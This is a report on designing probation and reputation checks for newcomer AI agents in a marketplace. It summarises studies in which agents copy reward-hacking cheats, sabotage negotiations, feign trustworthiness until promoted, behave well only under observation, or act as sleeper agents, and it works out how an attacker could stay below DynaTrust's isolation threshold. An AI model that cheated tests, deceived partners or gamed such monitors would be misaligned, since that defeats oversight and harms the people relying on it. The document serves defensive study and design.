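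Reviewers also become less careful. Weber and Taneja point out that a low rate of corrections can mean a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. They recommend planting test cases occasionally. If a reviewer misses four out of ten planted errors, reviewing 25% of orders is only as effective as reviewing 15% perfectly.

AI reviewers are cheaper, but they can also start checking less. In the experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models checked a teammate with a good record roughly 60–85% less than the same models did without memory. This saved effort, and agents that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. But it would also help a newcomer that behaves well only until the checks stop. The marketplace should therefore have ordinary software, rather than the reviewing agent, choose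 what to review.

### Shielding members from a bad example

The exposure formula counts only the harm that the newcomer itself does, but a newcomer can also change how members behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade cheating by writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that would fail or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' work, which showed whether the system had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% where the file contained only honest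 work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents that saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always labelled "rejected", went on to cheat. Their own correct programs had failed the test, so they may have cheated because the file contained code that passed.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without any labels. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents kept silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, no agents cheated except those set up to do so, so the spread of cheating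 depends heavily on the task.

Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw one. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents using exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. But it notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat.

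The results suggest keeping the work of a newcomer on probation out of members' view until someone has checked it. Suppose a supplier's agent on probation finds that it can pass the marketplace's quality check by sending the same photograph with every load. Other suppliers' agents that can see its reports may do the same, even after the marketplace has rejected the reports and suspended the newcomer. The marketplace should also remove the reports, though nobody has tested whether this works. Vaid names this as a question for future research.

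Warnings should come early. In teams where one agent had cheated and the file carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

Newcomers may also need protection from each other. If they share a sandbox where they can read each other's work, an honest agent could learn to cheat before it meets any members. Separate sandboxes would prevent this, but the community would learn less about how an agent behaves around others.

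### Newly seen agents

Some systems let whoever deals with newcomers decide how to handle them. NANDA, a project with roots at MIT, is building an index agents can use to find each other across the internet. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "newly seen agents" for those that registered recently and have little verifiable information about their skills or reputation. It calls them a significant risk and says protecting others from them is critical, but it doesn't propose specific limits, a waiting period or a level of review.

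They do list some powers that a probation would need. Administrators should be able to look up who owns an agent, see its past tasks and pause or stop it at once. Pausing matters for exposure because detecting a problem limits the damage only if someone can act on it. However, these powers are meant for a business overseeing its own agents. A stranger who finds an agent through the index can only refuse to deal with it.

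The index in the NANDA paper's design would make it easy to refuse agents, because a search can exclude those that lack a particular certificate and an agent's entry can include reputation scores. If every buyer filtered out agents without a score, a new timber supplier would never get the first order it needs to earn a score. A marketplace with a probation can avoid this by listing newcomers with a clear label and a low cap on orders.

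### Room to show ability

Tight limits can still defeat the purpose of a probation, because a skilled agent and a mediocre one may look the same on a task as simple as buying hinges. The skilled agent's operator may then move it to another community.

One remedy is to limit each skill separately. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for agents within a business, lets a sales agent assess potential customers freely but negotiate contracts only in "shadow" mode. Only a person can increase the agent's freedom in a skill, though software can reduce it. The marketplace could similarly let the purchasing agent buy hinges freely but only draft its oak orders, which a manager at the furniture company would place or correct. The drafts would show the agent's judgement at no risk to suppliers, but not how it reacts when a supplier refuses its terms.

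Operators who want their agents to have more freedom from the start could also accept a harder test. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) makes this a design rule, with more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents that may decide more on their own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a third party issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy an agent should have, given its parts and surroundings. Other agents could read the certificate, so a newcomer with good results elsewhere wouldn't have to start from nothing. Both the design rule and the certificate are still proposals.

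A deposit is a quicker way to raise the limit than building a good record. If the furniture maker put up $2,500, the marketplace could raise the limit from $50 to $500 an order, and the deposit would cover the whole exposure. Deposits favour operators with money, so they should be an alternative to a good record and not a requirement.

None of these remedies fully helps an agent whose only job is to make large, irreversible deals, such as signing annual supply contracts. The job has no smaller deals to practise on, so any low limit the marketplace set would stop the agent from working. Instead, a person has to approve each contract until there are enough to judge the agent by.

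## Deciding when probation ends

An agent that has placed 50 orders without trouble may be reliable or lucky. Before the marketplace lifts its limits on the agent, someone has to decide how long a good record must be, which orders count towards it and whose reports to believe.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each order has the same chance *p* of failing, whatever happened on earlier orders. An order fails if the agent breaks a marketplace rule or a promise to a supplier. The chance of *n* clean orders in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. So 300 clean orders support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

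| Clean orders | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an agent failing 1% of the time gets this far | Chance that an agent failing 5% of the time gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 280 | 1.1% | 6% | Under 0.001% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | Under 0.001% |

Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffered a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, warns that the rule can suggest a higher rate than the true one. A flawless agent with 50 orders still has an upper bound of 5.8%, simply because the sample is so small.

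The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the marketplace reviews a random quarter of 300 orders, it has 75 observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 4%. If the reviewer also misses 40% of failures, the bound is about 6.6%.

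Under the tapering review schedule suggested earlier, the marketplace needs 950 orders to collect 300 reviews, which takes about seven weeks at 20 orders a day. With the reviewer who misses four failures in ten, it needs 1,750 orders and more than twelve weeks. For failures that come to light without a reviewer, such as an unpaid bill that the supplier will complain about, every order counts, whether or not it was reviewed.

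### The Beta reputation score

The rule of three applies only to records with no failures. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposes a score that also handles failures. The score is calculated from two numbers that both start at 1, which assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each good order adds one to the first number, and each bad order adds one to the second. The score is the first number divided by the sum of both, so a newcomer starts at 0.5.

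After 50 good orders, the numbers are (51, 1) and the score is 51/52, or 0.981. The two numbers also define a probability curve for the agent's true success rate, which gives a 5% chance that the true rate is below 0.943. One failure would lower the score to 0.962 and this lower bound to 0.912.

The lower bound is the better basis for promotion because it accounts for the length of the record. An agent with 25 good orders and no failures scores 0.963, slightly more than one with 50 good orders and one failure. But its lower bound is only 0.891, compared with 0.912 for the agent with the longer record. An agent needs 298 good orders and no failures to raise its lower bound to 0.99, close to the 300 given by the rule of three.

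A partial failure, such as a delivery that arrived late but intact, might add half a point to each number. The marketplace can also give large orders more weight, so that hundreds of trivial purchases don't dominate the score.

Another option is to give older ratings less weight. Before adding each new rating, the marketplace multiplies the old totals by a factor such as 0.99. This keeps the score up to date if the agent changes, but it also limits how much evidence can accumulate. With a factor of 0.99, the total of good ratings can never exceed 100, so the lower bound can't exceed 0.971 however long the agent behaves well. A marketplace that wants proof of a failure rate below 1% needs a factor closer to 1.

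*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested the score on AI agents in a series of 20 negotiations. Five agents bargained over a project, and one secretly wanted the talks to fail. After each negotiation, every agent counted the good and bad things it had seen each of the others do, and the Beta formula turned the counts into scores. In the main setting, honest agents ranked the saboteur last in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments.

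Honest agents averaged scores of 0.75 to 0.80, while the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about the same as a stranger. The agents reported plenty of good behaviour by honest partners but much less of the saboteur's bad behaviour. A fixed pass mark of 0.95 would have excluded everyone. The marketplace should therefore set its pass mark by checking how known good and bad agents score under its own reporting system.

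Accurate scores didn't help much on their own either. When Sarker and colleagues gave agents the scores without advice on using them, the agents did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without scores. With explicit advice, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points for one of the two models they focused on, and by less for the other. A community that publishes scores should also decide how they will be used.

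### A test that stops when the evidence is clear

A fixed target of 300 orders wastes time on agents that are obviously bad. In a sequential test, the gatekeeper reviews the evidence after every order and stops as soon as it is strong enough to decide. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s for checking manufactured goods.

The marketplace first chooses a failure rate it would accept, say 1%, and one it would not, say 5%. It also chooses how often it is willing to be wrong, say 5% of the time in each direction. The test then works like a running bet:

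1. The odds start at 1 to 1.
2. A clean order is slightly more likely to come from the better agent, so each one multiplies the odds in the newcomer's favour by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042.
3. A failure is five times as likely to come from the worse agent, so each one divides the odds by five.
4. At 19 to 1 in favour, the marketplace promotes the newcomer. At 19 to 1 against, it rejects the newcomer. Until then, probation continues.

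The marketplace promotes a newcomer with no failures after 72 orders. One failure adds about 39 clean orders, for a total of 111, and a second raises the total to 150. If the first two orders both fail, the odds are 25 to 1 against the agent, and the marketplace rejects it. But if at least seven clean orders come before the second failure, probation continues.

The test needs only 72 clean orders because it only compares two failure rates, 1% and 5%, while the rule of three sets an upper bound on the rate. After 72 clean orders, 1% explains the record much better than 5%, but the upper bound is still 4.1%. An agent that fails 2.5% of the time, between the two rates, has a roughly even chance of promotion.

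Stricter standards lengthen probation. Cutting the risk of wrongful admission from 5% to 1% raises the requirement from 72 clean orders to 111. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5% takes 734 clean orders.

The share of promoted agents that are bad also depends on how many bad agents apply, so it can differ greatly from the 5% error rate. Suppose 100 good agents and 10 bad ones apply. The test promotes about 95 of the good ones and probably at most one of the bad ones. If an attacker registers 900 bad agents instead of 10, about 45 get through, and almost a third of the new members are bad. The same test therefore protects a community much less when identifiers are easy to get.

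### EigenTrust and Deliberative Curation

In their basic forms, the Beta score and the sequential test give every report equal weight, so a supplier owned by the furniture maker's friends could inflate its record by reporting dozens of perfect orders. EigenTrust gives more weight to reports from participants whom others trust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where some users offered fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*).

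Each participant divides its trust among the partners that have served it well. If a supplier holds 2% of all the trust in the marketplace and gives a tenth of it to the purchasing agent, the supplier contributes 0.2 percentage points to the agent's share. The supplier's 2% depends on who trusts the supplier, so the program repeats the calculation until the shares settle. In each round, a fixed fraction of trust also goes to a few participants chosen in advance, such as the network's founders. This stops a group whose members trust only each other from keeping all the trust that reaches it.

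In simulations where malicious users acted separately, about 10% of downloads were fake, even when these users made up as much as 70% of the network. Most of the fake downloads came from honest users' mistakes. However, the system depends heavily on the founders or other users trusted in advance, and it fails if one of them belongs to a group of colluding malicious users.

EigenTrust is a poor basis for promotion on its own. Its trust shares are relative, so two agents with equal shares may both be excellent or both be mediocre. A share of zero can mean either that an agent behaved badly or that nobody has dealt with it. Kamvar and colleagues also had to reserve a 10% chance of selection for participants with no trust, because newcomers might otherwise never have got a first chance.

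*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines EigenTrust with the Beta score in a three-tier protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Agents propose entries and vote on other agents' proposals. An agent's voting weight blends its Beta score with its EigenTrust share, within a set minimum and maximum.

| Tier | Requirement | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | None beyond entry | Propose entries, which go into a separate queue for closer checking |
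| Established | A minimum number of interactions and a minimum Beta score | Review and vote with standard weight |
| Trusted | A higher Beta score | Dispute accepted entries and sit on panels that decide disputes |

Johnson leaves each community to set the thresholds. The minimum number of interactions is important because the protocol uses the average Beta score, not its lower bound, so an agent with two good entries and no failures already scores 0.75. Another weakness is that reviewers gain reputation by voting with the eventual majority, even when the majority is wrong.

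In simulations of 100 agents and 1,000 entries, with 40% of the agents honest, 82.6% of the entries accepted under the protocol were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. With 25% honest agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Weighting votes by reputation accounted for 3.2 points in the first case and 6.9 in the second. Hiding votes until everyone had voted made more difference, at 8.2 and 8.6 points, because some agents copied whoever had the best reputation.

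None of this tests promotion, because the same 100 agents took part from start to finish and no newcomer joined. The agents were also simple programs with fixed habits, not language models. Johnson reports wrongful sanction rates of 3.3% in the first case and 6.8% in the second, but also reports that no agent in any run broke enough rules to trigger a sanction. The rates therefore don't show how often the protocol would punish innocent agents.

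### Time, counts, endorsements and human decisions

A community can promote newcomers on four main grounds, and an operator can game each of them.

| Ground for promotion | What it can show | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time since entry | Whether delayed problems appear | Register many agents early and leave them idle |
| Number of clean actions | How often the agent fails at such work | Place trivial orders, or trade with accomplices |
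| Members' endorsements | Whether partners were satisfied | Swap endorsements, buy them or control the endorsers |
| A person's decision | Whether the circumstances explain a good or bad record | Present only the best work, or send more applications than anyone can read carefully |

A waiting period alone reveals almost nothing about an idle agent, and Johnson calls it a weak barrier against patient attackers. But it is useful alongside a count of orders. If the furniture maker's invoices fall due after 30 days, an order placed last week doesn't yet show whether the buyer pays. The marketplace should count an order only after its payment date has passed.

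An order count is harder to game if orders with accomplices and very small orders add little to it. The marketplace could count at most ten orders with any one supplier and ignore suppliers that share an operator with the newcomer. It could also count only orders above a minimum value, though that minimum has to be within the newcomer's spending limit.

Endorsements draw on information the marketplace doesn't have, such as whether an agent was honest about a delay, but they are easy to fake. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805 to a buyer who became suspicious just before paying. Two of the men had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales.

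If members vote on promotion, their votes should stay secret until the count. Whether to weight votes by reputation may depend on how many people vote. Johnson replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate each other's corrections to posts. For notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the reputation-weighted protocol matched the official decision 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a simple majority. For notes with more than 200 ratings, it matched 95.0% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a simple majority. The raters were people, so this is only weak evidence that weighting suits small panels of agents.

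A human reviewer can notice things that aren't counted, such as a supplier that complains about every new buyer. But people can be persuaded, so they should review a random selection of orders rather than ones the operator chose. An AI reviewer is vulnerable to prompt injection in the work it reviews.

For the purchasing agent, a sensible rule would combine these grounds. The sequential test would determine when the record is good enough, using only orders that are past their payment date. A person would then review the failures and a random sample of the successes before approving the promotion. This order would save the person's time, because they would review only agents that had already passed the test.

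### Where the statistics mislead

All the calculations above treat orders as independent, but an agent's mistakes tend to occur in clusters. Suppose the purchasing agent placed its 300 orders in 30 batches of ten and handled every order in a batch the same way. The marketplace has then seen only 30 independent decisions, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 10%. Adding up the records of the furniture maker's forty buyers doesn't solve this. If they share a model and instructions, a shortage of oak that confuses one will probably confuse all of them.

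The same problem affects reviewers. Two AI reviewers built on the same model are likely to miss the same faults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Success on easy orders is also weak evidence of success on hard ones. If 290 of the 300 clean orders were for hinges and ten were for oak, the upper bound for oak is 26%. A single figure for all 300 would hide this. The marketplace could promote the agent for hinges now and for oak later, much as some designs described earlier limit each skill separately.

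Rare disasters are even harder to assess, because an agent's record usually contains none. Suppose an agent leaks a supplier's confidential designs once in every 10,000 orders. It has a 97% chance of completing 300 orders without a leak. Showing that an agent's leak rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean orders, or more than four years at 20 a day. If each leak costs $1 million, the expected loss at that rate is $100 an order, 200 times the loss from an agent that wastes $50 on one order in a hundred.

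No realistic probation can rule out failures of this kind. The marketplace should keep some restrictions on members after probation, such as limits on access to confidential files, and test for these rare failures directly in a sandbox. For example, a simulated supplier could offer the agent a good price in return for a rival's designs.

The record may also describe an agent that is behaving well only until promotion, or one whose operator has since changed it.

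### Extending probation and rejecting newcomers

Extending probation is reasonable when the evidence is still unclear, but the marketplace must not let agents restart the count after each failure. Suppose it promotes any agent that completes 72 clean orders in a row, however many attempts that takes. An agent that fails 5% of the time would pass after about 780 orders on average, or 39 days at 20 a day. Given enough time, every agent would pass. The sequential test prevents agents from passing by waiting for a lucky run, because old failures continue to count against them.

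An extension needs a limit too. An agent with a failure rate of about 2.5% can keep the test undecided for a long time, while a person has to keep reviewing its orders. The marketplace might stop the test at 300 reviewed orders and let a person decide. It could also give an agent that is useful but not quite good enough for full membership a lasting intermediate status, with low limits and light monitoring.

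A fault that the operator can repair calls for a different response from fraud. Johnson proposes a quarantine in which broken agents keep submitting work, but to a low-priority queue, while the operator repairs them. Random errors, such as duplicate orders or garbled messages, suggest a malfunction, while errors that consistently benefit someone suggest bad intent. Ordinary sanctions apply once the quarantine's time limit passes, so an operator can't use "my agent is broken" as a permanent excuse. The simulations did not test this measure separately. After a repair, the marketplace should start a new test, since the old record describes a different version of the agent.

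Rejection rules should also cover the operator's next attempt. Johnson lets an agent resubmit a rejected entry a limited number of times, after a waiting period and with new evidence or a real revision. A similar rule could apply to rejected newcomers if the marketplace counts attempts per operator, not per identifier.

### Reasons and appeals

An operator needs to know why the marketplace rejected its agent so that it can fix the agent or contest a mistaken rejection. In Johnson's protocol, every vote comes with a reason from a fixed list, such as "inaccurate" or "unsourced". For a rejected purchasing agent, the notice should identify the orders that counted as failures, the rule each one broke and the standard the agent didn't meet. It should not reveal which orders were planted tests or how the software chooses orders for review.

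Appeals matter a great deal because the test can reject an agent after only two orders. If the agent's first two orders fail, the odds against it are 25 to 1 and the marketplace rejects it. If an appeal shows that the supplier caused one of the failures, the odds fall to 5 to 1 against and probation should continue. A rival could also get a good newcomer rejected with only two false complaints in the first days. The marketplace could prevent some of this by checking each complaint before counting it.

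Johnson offers useful rules for disputes. A new panel with none of the original reviewers decides the dispute. If the panel can't agree, an arbiter judges whether the process was fair, not who was right about the content. If someone contests that ruling too, a human administrator steps in. An agent that files a frivolous dispute loses reputation, which discourages harassment.

But these rules concern entries in the knowledge base, and only agents in the trusted tier may file a dispute, so newcomers, the agents most likely to need an appeal, can't start one. A marketplace should let the operator appeal on the newcomer's behalf, perhaps for a small fee that it refunds if the appeal succeeds.

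Part of the process could run automatically. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents sign records of their instructions, answers and use of tools. The system stores a fingerprint of each batch of 128 records on a blockchain. When a dispute arises, software retrieves the records, checks that nobody has altered them and compares them with a list of rules. It can then change an agent's permissions without human involvement.

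This works for clear violations, such as using a forbidden tool. It can't determine whether "good-quality oak" was a fair description of a load with a few knots. A signed record can also be false. Hu and colleagues measured how well the system detects attacks and how fast it stores records, but not whether its rulings were correct. For now, it seems safer to use such software to gather evidence and let a person decide appeals.

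### Records from other communities

A purchasing agent that has behaved well for two years in one marketplace normally joins the next with no reputation. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) describes this as an open problem and reviews several proposals. In one, reputation systems exchange ratings through a standard set of messages. In another, each part of a network has a node that keeps reputation scores. When an agent moves, it names its previous node, and the new node looks up the agent's score in a central store.

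In Lygizou and Kalles's own model, the agent carries its record and uses it to judge whether it can do a job. This reduces communication and needs no central store. But the model assumes honest agents, and a dishonest one could delete its failures or invent successes. A gatekeeper would need records signed by the communities that issued them. Even then, an operator could show a good record from one community and leave out a ban from another, so the marketplace should ask for a full list of past memberships and reject any operator it catches hiding one.

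How much a foreign record should count depends on how far the marketplace trusts the community that issued it. Jøsang and Ismail give a formula for discounting second-hand reports. Suppose another marketplace reports *r* good orders and no bad ones, and that its past reports turned out right *g* times and wrong *b* times. The record then counts as

2*gr* / ((*b* + 2)(*r* + 2) + 2*g*)

good orders. If the other marketplace was right 8 times out of 10, its report of 300 good orders counts as about 4. If it was right 98 times out of 100, the same report counts as about 42. A longer record adds little, since the figure can never exceed 2*g*/(*b* + 2), which is 4 in the first case and 49 in the second. If the marketplace has no experience of the other community, the report counts for nothing. This also protects it against an operator that sets up a fake marketplace to award its own agents perfect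 records.

The formula doesn't account for whether the record is relevant. Two years of buying office paper is weak evidence that an agent can buy oak, and its record may also have been earned with a different model from the one it uses now. A community with few reviewers may also report no failures because nobody looked for any. The marketplace should therefore ask how many orders the other community reviewed, and count only those that resemble the work the agent will do next.

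A good record in another community is most useful for shortening probation. The purchasing agent could skip the sandbox and start with a limit of $200 an order instead of $50, but the marketplace would still run its own test before promoting it. A ban elsewhere should prompt a closer look but not automatic rejection, because the other community may have made a mistake or wanted to keep the agent from leaving.

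## Agents that wait out probation or change after it

Probation catches only agents that misbehave before it ends. The strongest objection to it is that it selects for patient operators, who may not be honest. An operator who plans to cheat can have an agent behave well until it is promoted, while an honest operator who needs full access soon may give up and go elsewhere.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a supplier plans to behave well until promotion, then take payment for timber it will never ship. The plan pays if:

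gain from the abuse > cost of waiting + expected loss of the deposit + value of continued membership

The value of continued membership is the honest profit the supplier gives up if the marketplace expels it. Suppose the fraud would bring in $3,000, waiting out probation costs $200, and the marketplace has an 80% chance of catching the supplier. If the supplier has put down a $2,500 deposit and could otherwise earn $5,000 in honest profit, its expected losses are $2,000 from the deposit and $4,000 from the profit. Adding the cost of waiting brings the total to $6,200, which is more than the fraud would bring in.

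A fraudster with no timber to sell has no honest profit to lose. Its total cost is $2,200, so it makes an $800 profit. To deter it with the deposit alone, the marketplace would have to require a deposit of $3,500.

A probation period may discourage a fraudster from applying, but the wait is over once the agent is promoted. After that, it gives the new member little reason to stay honest, except that a replacement agent would have to wait too.

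Membership also loses its value to an operator who is about to leave. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left. The researchers simulated a market in which GPT-4o ran both sellers and buyers. When questioned before acting, every seller showed an intention to exploit the final rounds, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity.

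Lei and colleagues also let sellers put money in escrow to back their claims. Selling a poor product as a good one earned $6, but a successful challenge cost the seller $8. Sales of misrepresented products fell from about 46 per run to 14. In a simulated price war, however, deception was about as common with escrow as without it. Each condition had only five runs, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

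Language models don't follow such calculations exactly. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes an agent that can overstate its confidence to win a fee, at some risk to its reputation. When the theory predicts that the agent will always exaggerate, it did so only about 72% of the time, because it overestimated how easily it would lose the user's trust. Penalties may therefore deter some agents slightly more than the formula implies, but this offers little protection if the operator has instructed the agent to commit fraud.

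### Why time alone is a weak deterrent

An operator can have a thousand agents wait out a 14-day probation at the same time. If an idle agent costs 50 cents a day to run, the wait costs $7 per agent, or $7,000 in all. If each agent could steal $50 after promotion, the operator would take $50,000. Probation would have to last 100 days for the wait to cost as much as a $50 theft brings in, and 1,000 days for a $500 theft.

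The same delay usually costs honest operators more than it costs attackers. If full membership would save the furniture maker $40 a day, a 14-day wait costs it $560, which is 80 times what the attacker pays for each idle agent.

Requiring real work raises the attacker's costs. If an agent loses $1 on each small order, the 72 clean orders in the earlier sequential test cost it $72. But reviewing those orders at $1.50 each costs the marketplace $108. The marketplace would spend more than the attacker on each such applicant, so it should charge for reviews as well as for entry tests.

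Agents can also build a record quickly. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun, which created a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and proposed 103 code changes to 95 projects within two weeks. After several projects accepted its work, it emailed maintainers to ask for paid jobs, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence. An attacker could build a reputation in the same way, though this case doesn't show that Kai Gritun was malicious.

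Some accounts look like contributors without doing the work. A June 2024 warning on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) described accounts that did this by commenting on or approving long-closed GitHub discussions.

More capable models may also be better at waiting out probation. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had agents play Avalon, a game in which hidden saboteurs try to make missions fail. When the model had more time to reason, saboteurs let early missions succeed to gain trust in 9 of 12 games, compared with 27 of 76 games with little reasoning. The sample is small and the game rewards deception, so the result is better evidence that models can use this strategy than that they tend to.

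### The xz Utils case

The best-known example of someone waiting patiently before abusing trust comes from human software development and involves xz Utils, a free compression tool. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tool for years.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and more followed. In the spring of 2022, several accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By the end of the year, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first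 release.

In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that used the software. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it about a month later while investigating slow logins. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) dates Jia Tan's GitHub account to January 2021, so Jia Tan had spent about three years building trust before adding the backdoor.

A longer probation would probably not have helped, because the early work was useful. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found only eight malicious changes. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, which other people rarely check closely. These contributions made Jia Tan look dependable but gave little evidence of whether it was safe to let Jia Tan publish releases without a second person's approval. After the discovery, Collin had to recheck almost three years of changes.

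To test whether software could have spotted the attacker, Nealon searched xz and 19 other projects for fairly new contributors who had approved their own changes without review. The search flagged four of 1,996 people. One was Jia Tan, and the other three appeared to be legitimate, including one who had become the lead maintainer after meeting the previous one in person. Nealon designed the search after the attack, with Jia Tan's behaviour in mind. A flag from such a search could justify a second review, but it would not be enough to accuse someone.

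The xz attacker spent years gaining control of one project. An operator with many agents could try the same thing in a hundred projects at once. Przymus and Durieux expect automation to make such attacks easier, and they suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool so that people don't earn trust for work a program did. That doesn't help in a community of agents, where programs do nearly all the work.

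### Good behaviour under observation

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may hide an ability during testing and use it after deployment. An announced probation is a long test, so its results may show only how the agent behaves while it expects to be watched closely.

Suppose an agent breaks the rules on 0.1% of orders during probation and on 5% afterwards. It has a 93% chance of completing 72 clean orders in a row during probation. The calculation is correct for those orders, but it does not cover the agent's later behaviour.

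The marketplace can look for a change by continuing to review random orders after promotion. If the agent now fails 5% of the time, 100 reviews have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If its failure rate is still 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. With 20 orders a day and 5% of them reviewed, collecting 100 reviews would take 100 days.

Making probation and membership look alike to the agent would also help. The marketplace could use the same message formats in both and not announce when reviews become less frequent. But an agent that can't place an order above $50 can easily work out that it is on probation. The operator should also know which limits apply and can tell the agent.

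### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against "sleeper agents", which behave well until a particular event triggers an attack. The defence is designed for teams of agents that work on tasks such as programming. A small model screens every instruction one agent sends another. If the instruction looks suspicious, a jury of trusted agents votes on whether to block it, with each vote weighted by the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

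The result also changes the sender's own score. As in the Beta reputation system, the program keeps a good total and a bad total for each agent, but bad actions count for more:

- After a safe action, good total = good total + *w*.
- After an unsafe action, bad total = bad total + *w* × Ψ.
- Trust = good total / (good total + bad total).

Here, *w* is larger for more critical tasks, and Ψ is a penalty factor much greater than 1. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and starts a clean copy with the same role but none of its memories.

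Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks in four agent frameworks with five models. There were five ordinary tasks for every attack.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These figures exclude the roughly 7% of attacks that the models refused on their own. DynaTrust stopped almost as many attacks as the strictest rule and disrupted honest work far less. An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7%.

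The longer an agent behaves well, the more violations it takes to bring its trust score down. For example, with Ψ = 10 and *w* = 1, an agent might start with a good total of 1 and a bad total of 0. After 50 safe actions, one violation lowers its score from 1.0 to 0.84, and it takes 12 violations in a row to push the score below 0.3. After 500 safe actions, it takes 117. A long good record therefore protects the patient attacker that the system is meant to stop. Capping the good total at 20 would reduce the number of violations needed to five in both cases.

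Similarly, in a trial of 100 turns that included 20 attacks, the sleeper agent attacked as early as turn 7, but the system did not isolate it until turn 69. Li and colleagues present this tolerance as a strength, because it spares agents that make occasional mistakes. The jury can also block individual attacks before the score falls far enough for isolation.

A larger penalty factor Ψ would isolate attackers sooner but hurt honest agents. At the experiments' false-alarm rate of 2.2% of actions, a faultless agent's score settles at about 0.82 with Ψ = 10 and at 0.31 with Ψ = 100. The lower score is barely above the cut-off, so an agent that also made a few real mistakes would lose its place. Even with Ψ = 10, an honest agent with 50 safe actions drops to 0.84 after a single error and needs 139 more safe actions to reach 0.95.

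With the same factor of 10, an attacker can stay above the 0.3 cut-off indefinitely if it misbehaves in fewer than about 19% of its actions. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would lower that limit to 2.4%, close to the false-alarm rate for honest agents. A marketplace that wants failure rates below 1% can't rely on this score alone.

DynaTrust also depends on most jurors being honest, and the voting adds delay and cost. Giving every agent a perfect score at the start suits a team whose developers chose all its agents, but an open community can't do that for strangers. A clean copy of an agent wouldn't help if the agent's operator were malicious.

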